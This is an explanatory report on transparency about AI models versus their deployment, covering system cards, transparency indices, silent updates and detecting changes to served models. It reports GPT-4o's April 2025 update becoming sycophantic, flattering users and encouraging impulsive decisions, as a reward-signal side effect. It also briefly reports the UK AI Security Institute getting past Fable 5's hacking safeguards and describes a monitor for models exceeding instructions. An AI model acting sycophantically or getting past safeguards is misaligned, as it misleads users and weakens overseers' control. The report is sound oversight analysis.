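# Transparency about AI models and secrecy about how they are deployed

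## Model documents and company conduct

Companies that develop large AI models publish documents about them, and some publish the models themselves. In these documents, they describe how a model performed in tests, what dangers they looked for and what protections they added. This is artifact-level disclosure, meaning information about the model itself. The public learns much less about deployment conduct, which is what a company does with a model once it is in use. This includes selling access directly or through other firms, monitoring customers' use to varying degrees, closing some accounts, advertising and changing the product.

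Abraham and Bucknall note in *Silent Updates* (2026) that regulators, business customers and researchers increasingly rely on the test results published in model documents as evidence of how a product behaves. Whether they are right to do so depends on how much of the product's behavior, and of the harm people do with it, comes from the model rather than the company that runs it.

### Models, weights and access

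A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on a broad body of text, images or other data, and that can serve many purposes, from answering questions to writing software. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further.

The main choice at release is who gets the weights. In an open release, the developer posts them for download and cannot turn the copies off. In a closed release, the developer keeps them on its own or partners' servers and lets customers send requests. People reach a closed model through the developer's own product, such as Anthropic's chat site claude.ai, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. A clinic's booking assistant, for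 example, may carry the clinic's name but use another company's model through an API. Companies called inference hosts also run models, often ones developed by others, and sell access to them. After an open release, deployment conduct therefore depends on whoever runs the copies.

### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers release each model with a "model card" of one to two pages, which has since become the standard document for a model. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. Researchers had been finding serious faults in commercial systems only after the products were in use. For example, they found that face recognition made more errors on darker-skinned women.

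"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a template with nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Developers are supposed to report results separately by age, sex, skin type and similar factors, and by combinations of these. They are also supposed to list uses the model is unsuited for, an idea Mitchell and colleagues took from warning labels on food and toys. Almost nothing in the template covers what the developer does after release. The closest entries are a version number and an address for questions.

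Many developers adopted model cards but filled them in unevenly. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,000 cards and, according to the summary in *MetaGAI* (2026), found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. Publishing a card also became something of a commitment for the largest developers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to disclosing its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that by April 2025 Google had put Gemini 2.5 Pro on the market without a card. The card Google later published was six pages long, and a governance expert quoted in Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* called its safety information "meager". Google said any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments was inaccurate.

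Other developers' documents grew longer. The longer kind is usually called a system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, its risks and the safeguards around it. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. A regular reader of such documents, writing on the forum LessWrong in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, put it at 319 pages and skipped parts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, appeared in September and has more than 200 pages. Google DeepMind still used the short form in July for *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a model card in which it promises "essential information".

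Few ordinary users read these documents. Smith and Luka (2026), in *Transparency in Generative AI Systems*, a guide for managers from the University of California, Berkeley, draw on a survey of 400 end users, developers and policymakers in which only 32% of the end users had ever opened a model card. The people who use the documents are mainly professionals, and some of them have doubts. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) interviewed 19 people from law, government and civil society. Many thought such documents valuable but feared that everyone would rely too much on transparency to change what companies do, and that companies would show off their laudable models and keep quiet about the risky ones. The second fear now looks less justified than the first, at least at the top of the market, since Anthropic's 319-page document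 covers the most capable model it had trained up to then.

### One card in detail

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards, and gives a few vetted partners Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted.

Most of Anthropic's card consists of test results. These start with catastrophic risks (chemical and biological weapons, AI that could automate AI research), followed by hacking ability, replies to harmful requests, and safety when the model works as an agent, taking actions on a user's behalf. The alignment assessment comes next and spends nearly 120 pages on whether the model does things its makers and users did not intend. The last two parts cover the model's possible welfare and, at length, its general ability. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself but also included outsiders' findings, some of them unwelcome.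 The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed only a few hours to get past the hacking safeguards for single questions, and about two more days to get some multi-step malicious work out of the model.

This is a lot of candor about a commercial product, but the card contains little about the business side. Anthropic's usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models, gets one sentence and a link in the introduction. The table of contents covers seven pages, and none of its headings concerns resellers, banned accounts or advertising.

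### The layers of a served system

Smith and Luka distinguish the model from the system, the full application that a company builds on one or more models. They point out that claude.ai and the programming tool Claude Code are different systems built on the same model. People usually use a model through such a system, and every layer of the system can change the answer.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, and it can greatly affect the model's behavior. Anthropic had an AI play users in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and measured how often Fable 5 responded appropriately throughout. Through the API, with no system prompt, it did so in 58% of conversations (±14 points). On claude.ai, where Anthropic had just revised the system prompt to address these faults, it did so in 96% (±6 points). The margins suggest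 a small sample, but the gap is well outside them, and the weights were the same. Anthropic encourages developers who build on the API to add comparable protections, but readers of the card can't tell which developers have done so.

Filters are separate programs, often AI models themselves, that screen requests and answers. In Fable 5, one filter scans the model's internal activity for signs of hacking work and passes anything suspicious to a second, which helps decide whether to block it. Routing determines which model replies. On claude.ai, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. The API refuses blocked requests by default, unless the developer has opted for a substitute model. In a test of building working attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 is nearly identical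 to Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, because the filters send such work to the older model. A member of the public and a vetted partner can therefore use the same weights but have very different capabilities.

Tools let a model act, for example by searching the web or running code, and settings control things such as how long it reasons before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* explains that GPT-5.5 Pro, which the company sells under a separate name, is the same underlying model on a setting that does more computation in parallel. Settings also affect test results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says that the company measures safety at the lowest reasoning settings in use, because these account for the vast majority of usage, and capability at the highest.

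The outermost layer is the user interface, which can affect how a model is monitored as well as how the page looks. With GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, OpenAI introduced a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor covers ChatGPT and one of the company's APIs but not another, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time.

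Cards are most informative about the weights. OpenAI ran Astra's main tests on harmful conversations without system-level safeguards, to make sure that the model's own behavior was good enough, and most of the GPT-5.5 results come from what OpenAI calls an "offline setting". This choice is defensible because good filters could otherwise hide a bad model, but it means that many of the figures describe something no customer uses. The 2026 cards also cover filters and routing, sometimes at length, but only as they stood around launch. Anthropic warns that its Fable 5 results hold for early June 2026, because it updates system prompts and filters on a different schedule from its models. The cards don't cover the prompts and tools that business customers add. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current governance frameworks concentrate on the model, while many changes after release happen in the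 layers above it, some of them through silent updates that alter the product's behavior without public notice.

### Rules and records

Distribution, one of the four main parts of deployment conduct, covers who gets the model and through whom. A developer may provide it directly, through an inference host, or, as with Mythos 5, only by invitation. This choice largely determines what the developer can monitor. Anthropic concedes that it is much less able to monitor its models at outside organizations than within its own.

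The second part, monitoring and enforcement, covers what the company observes about people's use and what it does when they break the rules. Both require data. According to the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, customers of Anthropic's Fable models must accept 30-day data retention for safety monitoring. Marketing is what the company tells buyers about the product's abilities and safety, which may or may not match its own test results. The last part is changes to the service after launch. For example, two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic changed the safeguard that responds when people use the model to develop rival frontier models, and recorded the change in the card's changelog.

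A company can publish a rule, a record, or both about how its models are deployed, and readers easily confuse the two. A usage policy is a rule. An enforcement record is data on how the company applied that policy: how many cases it flagged, how many a person reviewed, how many accounts it closed, how many customers appealed, and what it referred to the police. Two companies can have identical policies even if one enforces its policy daily and the other has never opened a case.

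In the Astra card, OpenAI goes somewhat further than stating the rule. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then add monitoring, restrict the account or ban it. This is a useful account of procedure, but nearly every step is one OpenAI "may" take, and the passage contains no count of accounts reviewed or banned. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports how its misuse monitor performed on a set of difficult examples, some of them from real traffic. This test is evidence that the monitor can catch abuse, but it is not a record of the abuse the monitor has caught. OpenAI publishes some records separately, and its *Deployment safety* site, which collects the system cards, links to transparency reports on data requests, content moderation and child safety.

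Records can mislead as well. A company that closed fifty accounts last quarter may have had few abusers, or it may hardly have looked.

### Two companies with one card

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell the same model with the same model card and the same usage policy, which forbids fraud. Alder logs requests, runs a detector over them and has six people investigate what it flags. Birch keeps no logs. A swindler opens twenty accounts with each company, planning to spend a month using the model to write letters to pensioners. Each letter looks harmless on its own, so the model rarely refuses. In the second week, an Alder employee notices that the twenty accounts there share one payment card and closes them. The Birch accounts stay in use for the whole month.

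A reader comparing the two companies' cards would find the same refusal rates. She could not tell which company would catch the swindler, how long it would take, or whether either had ever closed an account. A real card in 2026 would probably describe monitoring, as OpenAI's does, but such a description mostly covers what a company may do rather than what it has done. Nor could she conclude that Birch is the more dangerous company. If the swindler writes nearly as good a letter unaided, or moves to an open model the day after Alder bans him, then Alder's six employees prevent very little. To find out how much they prevent, she would need figures on cases flagged, accounts closed and victims' complaints. Alder could choose to supply at least the first two, but Birch could not because it never collected them.

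## What AI companies disclose and what they leave out

Alder and Birch are invented companies. The broadest count of what real developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard run by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), graded 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, from the size of the training data to statistics on banned accounts.

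In these results, AI companies scored slightly better on transparency about deployment than about their models, so it is wrong to say simply that they are open about models and closed about deployment. However, they scored better on deployment largely by publishing rules, and most of them published very little about what happens under those rules.

### How the index works

The 100 questions, called indicators, cover a model from development to use. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators concern what goes into a model, such as training data, human labor and computing power. Thirty "model" indicators concern the finished model and its release, including test results, risks and safeguards. The 36 "downstream" indicators come closest to covering how a company deploys its model. They include how much people use the model, who the customers are, what the company's rules forbid and how it enforces them.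 A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies.

Each indicator has a standard for what counts. For example, a company gets the point for amount of usage only if it discloses the number of queries per month, to one significant figure, for each of its five largest distribution channels, so reporting millions of daily users would not be enough.

In April 2025 the team wrote to 23 companies. Seven agreed to write reports on themselves: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its staff were too busy. The team considered six others too important to leave out (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), so it compiled their reports from public documents.

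For those six, an AI agent built on Claude 4 searched alongside the humans. It added almost nothing on upstream indicators, where the answer is usually deep inside one or two long documents, but it found material the humans had missed on 3 to 14 downstream indicators per company. Information about deployment tends to be scattered across help pages, policies and announcements, and even specialists overlook some of it.

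Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 answers. They agreed on 89.4% of them, up from 85.3% in 2024, and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to respond. On average, companies clarified or corrected about 19 answers, and their scores rose by nearly ten points.

The high agreement suggests that the standards are clear, but it isn't evidence that the answers are true, because the team grades what a company discloses and doesn't inspect the company. Scores also depend heavily on effort. The seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54 points, and the other six average 25. Part of that gap is probably a difference in attitude, but part of it exists because outsiders can't find unpublished information, such as an organization chart. IBM, the top scorer, followed the format of the team's sample answers almost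 throughout. The Stanford institutes that house the index have partnerships with IBM and with Google, which came fifth. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and say they did not affect the results.

### The scores and the fall since 2024

The average score in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100. The table gives each company's total, then the share of available points it earned in three groups of downstream indicators. "Usage policy" covers the rules and their enforcement, "usage data" covers how much people use the model and what they use it for, and "impact" covers which customers and products use it.

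| Company | Total | Usage policy | Usage data | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| Writer | 72 | 80% | 100% | 86% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 80% | 20% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 100% | 60% | 29% |
| Google | 41 | 80% | 0% | 29% |
| Amazon | 39 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 31 | 40% | 0% | 14% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
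| Mistral | 18 | 60% | 0% | 14% |
| Midjourney | 14 | 60% | 20% | 29% |
| xAI | 14 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 41 | 69% | 25% | 29% |

The paper gives two different totals for Anthropic (46 and 43) and for Meta (31 and 28). The higher figures are correct. With them, the 13 totals add up to 529, which gives the published average of 40.69. They also fit the published changes from 2024, when Meta scored 60 and then, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lost 29 points.

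The average score fell 17 points from its 2024 level of 58, and Stanford's institute for human-centered AI announced the new results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Some of the decline is real, but the drop in the average greatly overstates it because the questions, the grading and the companies all changed in the same year.

Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from older ones, and nine were unchanged. Several became stricter. In earlier editions, a company could get a point for listing vague abilities such as "text generation", but now it has to name the specific abilities it optimized for in the last stage of training. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, although Anthropic engaged extensively with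 its draft scores.

The change in which companies were scored mattered even more. Nine companies appear in both editions, and the published changes in their scores imply that their average fell by only five or six points. Seven of the nine scores fell, including Mistral's by 37 points and Meta's by 29, while IBM's rose by 31 and Writer's by 16. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) average 21.5, and adding them accounts for about half of the 17-point fall in the overall average.

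The earlier rise in the average score is also hard to interpret. The first edition, in 2023, had an average of 37. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the same 100 indicators, but the team asked companies for reports instead of relying on public information. In those reports, companies released new information on an average of nearly 17 indicators each.

Individual answers are better evidence of a decline, and they show that some large developers became more secretive about particular things. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had previously given as 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Meta's technical report for Llama 2 listed the behaviors the company restricted, but Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

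Wan and colleagues published the paper in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, but in July 2026 Stanford CRFM still listed the December 2025 edition as its latest. The scores therefore describe companies in mid-2025, when the flagship models were Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Upstream scores may have improved since then. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties starting in August 2026, and Wan and colleagues expect the next edition to reflect this.

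### What companies leave out about their models

On average, companies earned 9.2 of the 34 upstream points (27%), 13.8 of the 30 model points (46%) and 17.8 of the 36 downstream points (49%). The difference between the model and downstream scores is too small to mean much, and it depends on where the team drew the line between the two categories. Eight of the model indicators concern release, including the terms of use, the main distribution channels and a change log, and companies average 69% on these. They average about 37% on the other 22, which concern the model itself.

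A few companies publish system cards of several hundred pages, but these mostly contain test results, and the index also covers how a company made its model. Midjourney and Mistral earned no upstream points, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI earned at most three each. Companies disclosed least about training data. Eight of the 13 disclosed nothing about its size, its mix of languages, its subject matter or how anyone could examine or reproduce it. Ten gave no information on the environmental impact of training.

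Companies that keep the inputs to their models secret are clearly choosing to, since IBM earned all 34 upstream points. IBM even published a budget for one of its Granite models, an estimated $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. But Granite is small by the standards of the leading labs, and IBM gives up less of a competitive advantage by disclosing how it builds its models than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

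Companies also leave out basic facts about the finished product. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI got no points on the four indicators covering a model's size, its architecture, the models it derives from and the computation it needs to produce an answer. Mitchell and colleagues' template begins with details of this kind.

All of the 13 companies except Midjourney published tests of what their model could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and published the results when they released it. Wan and colleagues point to incentives, since good capability scores help sell a model and a published risk can help someone sue. Three companies (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) measured how well their safeguards worked and published the results.

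Outsiders can rarely repeat AI companies' tests of their models. Two companies, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts needed to reproduce their capability tests. Only IBM did so for its risk tests, and no company did so for tests of its safeguards.

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on a test's questions and answers can score well from memory, so a reader who sees a score of 90% on a mathematics test can't tell how much of it reflects mathematical ability. Publishing the overlap would be uncomfortable because it would probably lower some headline results. It would also be laborious, because a developer would have to search its whole training set for every test question.

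### Open weights and open information

The five developers with open flagship models score higher on transparency than the eight with closed ones, averaging 50 to 35. But the lead depends heavily on IBM: without IBM, the open developers' average drops to 39.

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, scored 32, 31 and 26, while Writer, whose model is closed, scored 72. Releasing a model's weights earns one point directly and makes a few others easier to get, because anyone can work out the model's size from the files. But the weights are only the result of training, and a user who downloads them doesn't learn what text the model was trained on, who labeled it or what the training cost.

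Open release also makes deployment harder to report on. DeepSeek got no points for usage data or impact, perhaps partly because it can't see what people do with copies of its models on their own machines. But it also runs a chat service, where it can see usage. It got no points for the indicators on monitoring after release either. These mainly cover channels to the outside world, such as a way for researchers to report flaws, a promise not to sue them for good-faith testing, and a procedure for reporting incidents of misuse. A company could document all of these without observing its users.

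### Rules without records

Within the downstream domain, companies disclose more about their policies and safeguards than about how their models are used and what impact they have. All 13 companies stated who may use their models and for what. Scores average 69% for usage policies, 67% for policies on how the model should behave, and 75% for safeguards for products built on the model, including advice to outside developers. The indicators in these three groups average about 71% overall, compared with 27% for those on usage data and impact.

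A usage policy is easy to publish, since a company needs to write one for its customers anyway, and it gives the company grounds for closing an account. Usage data and customer lists are harder to publish because a company must collect them first, and they can interest competitors, journalists and lawyers.

The usage-policy score shows the same split on a smaller scale. Two of its five indicators cover who may use the model and what for, and every company got both. The other three cover how the company enforces the policy, whether it publishes enforcement statistics, and whether the policy varies by region. Only Anthropic got all three. Six companies, including OpenAI, got just one, and Meta got none, which left it with a usage-policy score of 40%.

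Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which contains Anthropic's answers and the team's reasons for each score, lists 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversals under the indicator on enforcement statistics. About one ban in 20 led to an appeal, and about one appeal in 35 succeeded. This is far more information about enforcement than a usage policy provides, but the entry gives neither the period nor the offenses. The low rate of reversals could mean that the bans were sound or that the appeals got little attention.

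Anthropic was also one of the more open companies about how its models were used. It had released an analysis of a million conversations, sorted by kind of task, and figures on usage by country. It said much less about its customers, giving no monthly user numbers, no split between consumers and businesses, and no list of its largest business customers. Asked for its five largest government contracts, it replied, "We cannot disclose this information," although the same entry links to an announcement offering Claude to all three branches of the US government.

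At least four other companies did no better on government contracts. Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI earned no points on any of the seven impact indicators, one of which covers disclosure of these contracts. That indicator is fairly lenient, since a company may leave out any contract whose existence it has legally agreed to keep secret.

The low scores for records are, if anything, too high. On many indicators, a company can also earn the point by stating that it lacks the information or doesn't follow the practice. For example, it can earn the point for enforcement statistics by reporting that it does not enforce its policy. Birch could therefore earn the same point as Alder by admitting that it keeps no logs. This scoring is defensible because a customer would want to know that nobody is enforcing the rules, but it means that a point doesn't always show that a company has disclosed a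 record.

Writer has full marks for usage data, yet Wan and colleagues report that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. They also report that IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, said they lack key information about how those businesses use their models. These admissions are useful and probably honest, but they also likely help produce two of the highest usage-data scores. The public therefore knows less about how the companies' models are used than the average score of 25% suggests.

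Companies may even stop describing how they enforce their policies. For the 2024 edition, OpenAI pointed to its GPT-4 system card, which explained that automated classifiers and human reviewers looked for violations and that repeat offenders could be warned, suspended or banned. In 2025 the corresponding passage, from the o3 system card, mentioned only that the model could refuse to create an image if a prompt might break the rules. OpenAI's enforcement may not have changed, but readers could not tell from the o3 card. The 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra again describes enforcement steps like those in the GPT-4 card, which is one reason not to treat the 2025 scores as current.

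OpenAI has also published more recent counts on its page *Trust & transparency*. It says it made 126,597 reports between January and June 2026 to the CyberTipline, the US channel for reporting suspected child sexual exploitation. In the same period it received 620 government requests for user data other than content, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. These counts cover child safety and government demands but leave out fraud, hacking and other breaches of the usage policy.

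Companies also publish some records because the law requires them to. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online services that carry other people's content must regularly report on their moderation, including complaints, government orders and their use of automated tools and human moderators. OpenAI publishes these reports through its Irish subsidiary.

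## Whether the tested model is the one being served

A system card helps a customer only if the developer tested the same model that answers her requests. To confirm this, she would need a chain of custody, a link between the tested model and the served system that she can check without relying on the company's word. Abraham and Bucknall looked for such links at nine AI developers in 2026 and found no complete one. The companies may well be serving exactly what they tested, but outsiders can't tell. A served system can change in several ordinary ways while its name and card stay the same.

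### How a system changes under the same name

Developers usually give each snapshot, or fixed version of a model, its own name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Many also offer an alias, a shorter name such as gpt-5 that points to one of the snapshots. When the developer moves the alias to a newer snapshot, every program that uses the alias gets a different model with its next request. Programmers like this because they get improvements without changing their code. Google and Anthropic both state in their documentation that their aliases move.

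A company can also edit the system prompt without changing the model's weights. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its programming tool Claude Code telling the model to keep most final answers under about 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that after users complained, it ran broader tests, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the instruction four days after adding it. It had already lowered the tool's default reasoning effort in March, with a notice to users, and reversed that change in April. In between, a bug made Claude Code discard the model's earlier reasoning in some long sessions. None of this affected the API, so a researcher testing the same models there that spring would not have detected the decline in Claude Code's quality.

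Filters and routing can change separately from both. When Fable 5 returned to service on July 1, 2026, after a suspension, it had the same name but a new filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The routing changed too. In June, blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic later wrote that blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. Anthropic announced these changes, so a diligent customer could have kept up with them.

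She would have had more trouble with the first version of the safeguard against developing rival models, which weakened Fable 5's answers without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the system card and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic, but users could not tell whether it had weakened a particular answer. Researchers protested within hours, and Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

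Whoever runs a model can also reduce its numerical precision, or quantize it, by storing each weight with fewer digits. This saves memory and money but can change the model's answers. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that companies may quietly serve quantized models to cut costs, and that quality and safety can suffer.

Some changes to a served model are accidental. InfoQ (2025) reported that in August 2025 a routing error at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, and that around the same time two other faults, one in server settings and one in a compiler, corrupted some answers from other Claude models. The faults went undetected for weeks, and no disclosure rule would have helped much during that time because a company can't report a change it hasn't noticed.

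An undisclosed change to filters or routing is a silent update in Abraham and Bucknall's sense if it materially affects what users get, even when the weights stay the same.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented example of a model changing substantially under the same name is GPT-4o. OpenAI launched it in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year, all under that name. One of these, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

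OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

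Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests and a trial with a small number of users, and both looked good. Some of its expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because the other results were positive. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, a ChatGPT user could therefore have talked to the old model, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt, and the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o.

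The original GPT-4o system card could not describe behavior that came from later training. OpenAI publishes system cards for what it calls "big new launches", and this was a routine update. The company did not announce it proactively because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations.

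This is OpenAI's own account, though an unflattering one. A chain of custody would have shown users on the first day that they had a different model, but not that it was sycophantic, which OpenAI's own tests had missed.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, to measure how much companies disclose about such changes. It has 29 questions on topics including version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and safety tests. They applied it to nine developers that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and used four further questions for seven inference hosts.

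The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44%. OpenAI earned the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Cohere earned 22 but came first by percentage, because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The individual answers are more informative than these totals, which mix important questions with minor ones, such as whether a changelog comes in a machine-readable format.

| What an outsider can find | Developers |
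|---|---|
| Versions or dates in model names | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to fix the version in use | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes marked in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| The tested snapshot named in the safety document | 1 of 9 |
| A way to confirm that the served system is the tested one | 0 of 9 |
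| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, and six compare the safety of successive versions. But they publish nothing that links the results to the system customers use.

Anthropic is the company that names the snapshot it tested, but Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. Anthropic states in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a cautious way to report danger, but those figures may not describe the model on sale.

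Changelogs mostly record new models and prices. It is unclear how many developers also record changes in the behavior of existing models, because Abraham and Bucknall give both four of nine and three of nine in the same sentence. Chatbots are even less transparent, as none of the seven developers that run one discloses which snapshot it uses at a given time.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies again, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. Scores in the middle of the range could easily shift by a point or two. The zeros are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall tried to disprove each one by searching manuals, archived pages and appendices. They consulted many of their sources in May 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI published the cards for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They stress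 that a low score reflects a lack of public evidence and does not show that a company misled anyone.

### Two attempts to follow the chain

GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the sample. OpenAI published a forty-page system card for it, with safety scores by category for several variants. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether those scores apply to the model her hospital is using. OpenAI calls the tested systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main in the card, but the model she finds in the API is named gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't include the dated snapshot that produced the scores. She can make a reasonable guess, but the API shows only the name OpenAI has assigned. Even if she guesses correctly, she can't check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind that name are the ones OpenAI tested. OpenAI's usage policies don't help, since they cover the whole service rather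 than particular snapshots.

DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, and over nineteen months the name referred to a succession of models across ten documented releases. A company that built a product on deepseek-chat at the start and never changed its code would have had its model replaced repeatedly. DeepSeek recorded the releases in its public notes, so a careful customer could have worked out which model she had on a given date. But a safety test of "deepseek-chat" is of little use without a date, because the name alone doesn't identify which model was tested.

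### The same model at different hosts

Customers can often get the same model from several companies, and the results may differ. Microsoft's Azure applies default content filters to GPT-5 models that OpenAI's own API does not have. Together AI discloses that it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at a reduced precision called MXFP4, while Groq runs the same weights without disclosing the precision. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to publish the precision of each model, which suggests that the others could too.

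Hosts also retire the same model at different times. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10. This matters less than a hidden change, since customers who stay on Bedrock keep the model they chose. But a customer who reads on Anthropic's site that a model has been retired might wrongly assume nobody still uses it.

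Six of the seven hosts met three of the four hosting criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. With so few criteria, the scores barely distinguish the hosts.

### Contracts that restrict testing

If companies don't supply proof, outsiders can run their own tests and compare the results with the card. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting such tests in their contract terms. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have a clause against using the service to develop competing products, or something similar, that a company could plausibly apply to a benchmark. The count therefore depends partly on a judgment about how lawyers might read these clauses.

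There is some reason to take that reading seriously. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a competing-product clause, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A university group isn't a direct rival, but it can't be sure a company will see it that way. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith testing.

### Detecting changes from outside

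Researchers monitor these services, and doing so has become very cheap. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's ordinary answers. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing among possible tokens with different probabilities. At a setting called temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same first token every time. For a few prompts, however, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic determine which one the model picks. These prompts are very sensitive to changes in the model, because even a slight adjustment to the weights breaks the tie.

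The tester first sends many very short random prompts, three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one first token. She then sends each of those prompts 50 times to record the normal mix of answers. Later she sends them again, three times each, and checks whether the mix has changed. With only three samples, the mix can seem to change when it hasn't. If two answers are equally likely, for example, all three samples will be the same a quarter of the time. Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged over five prompts, and when they monitored real services they counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days.

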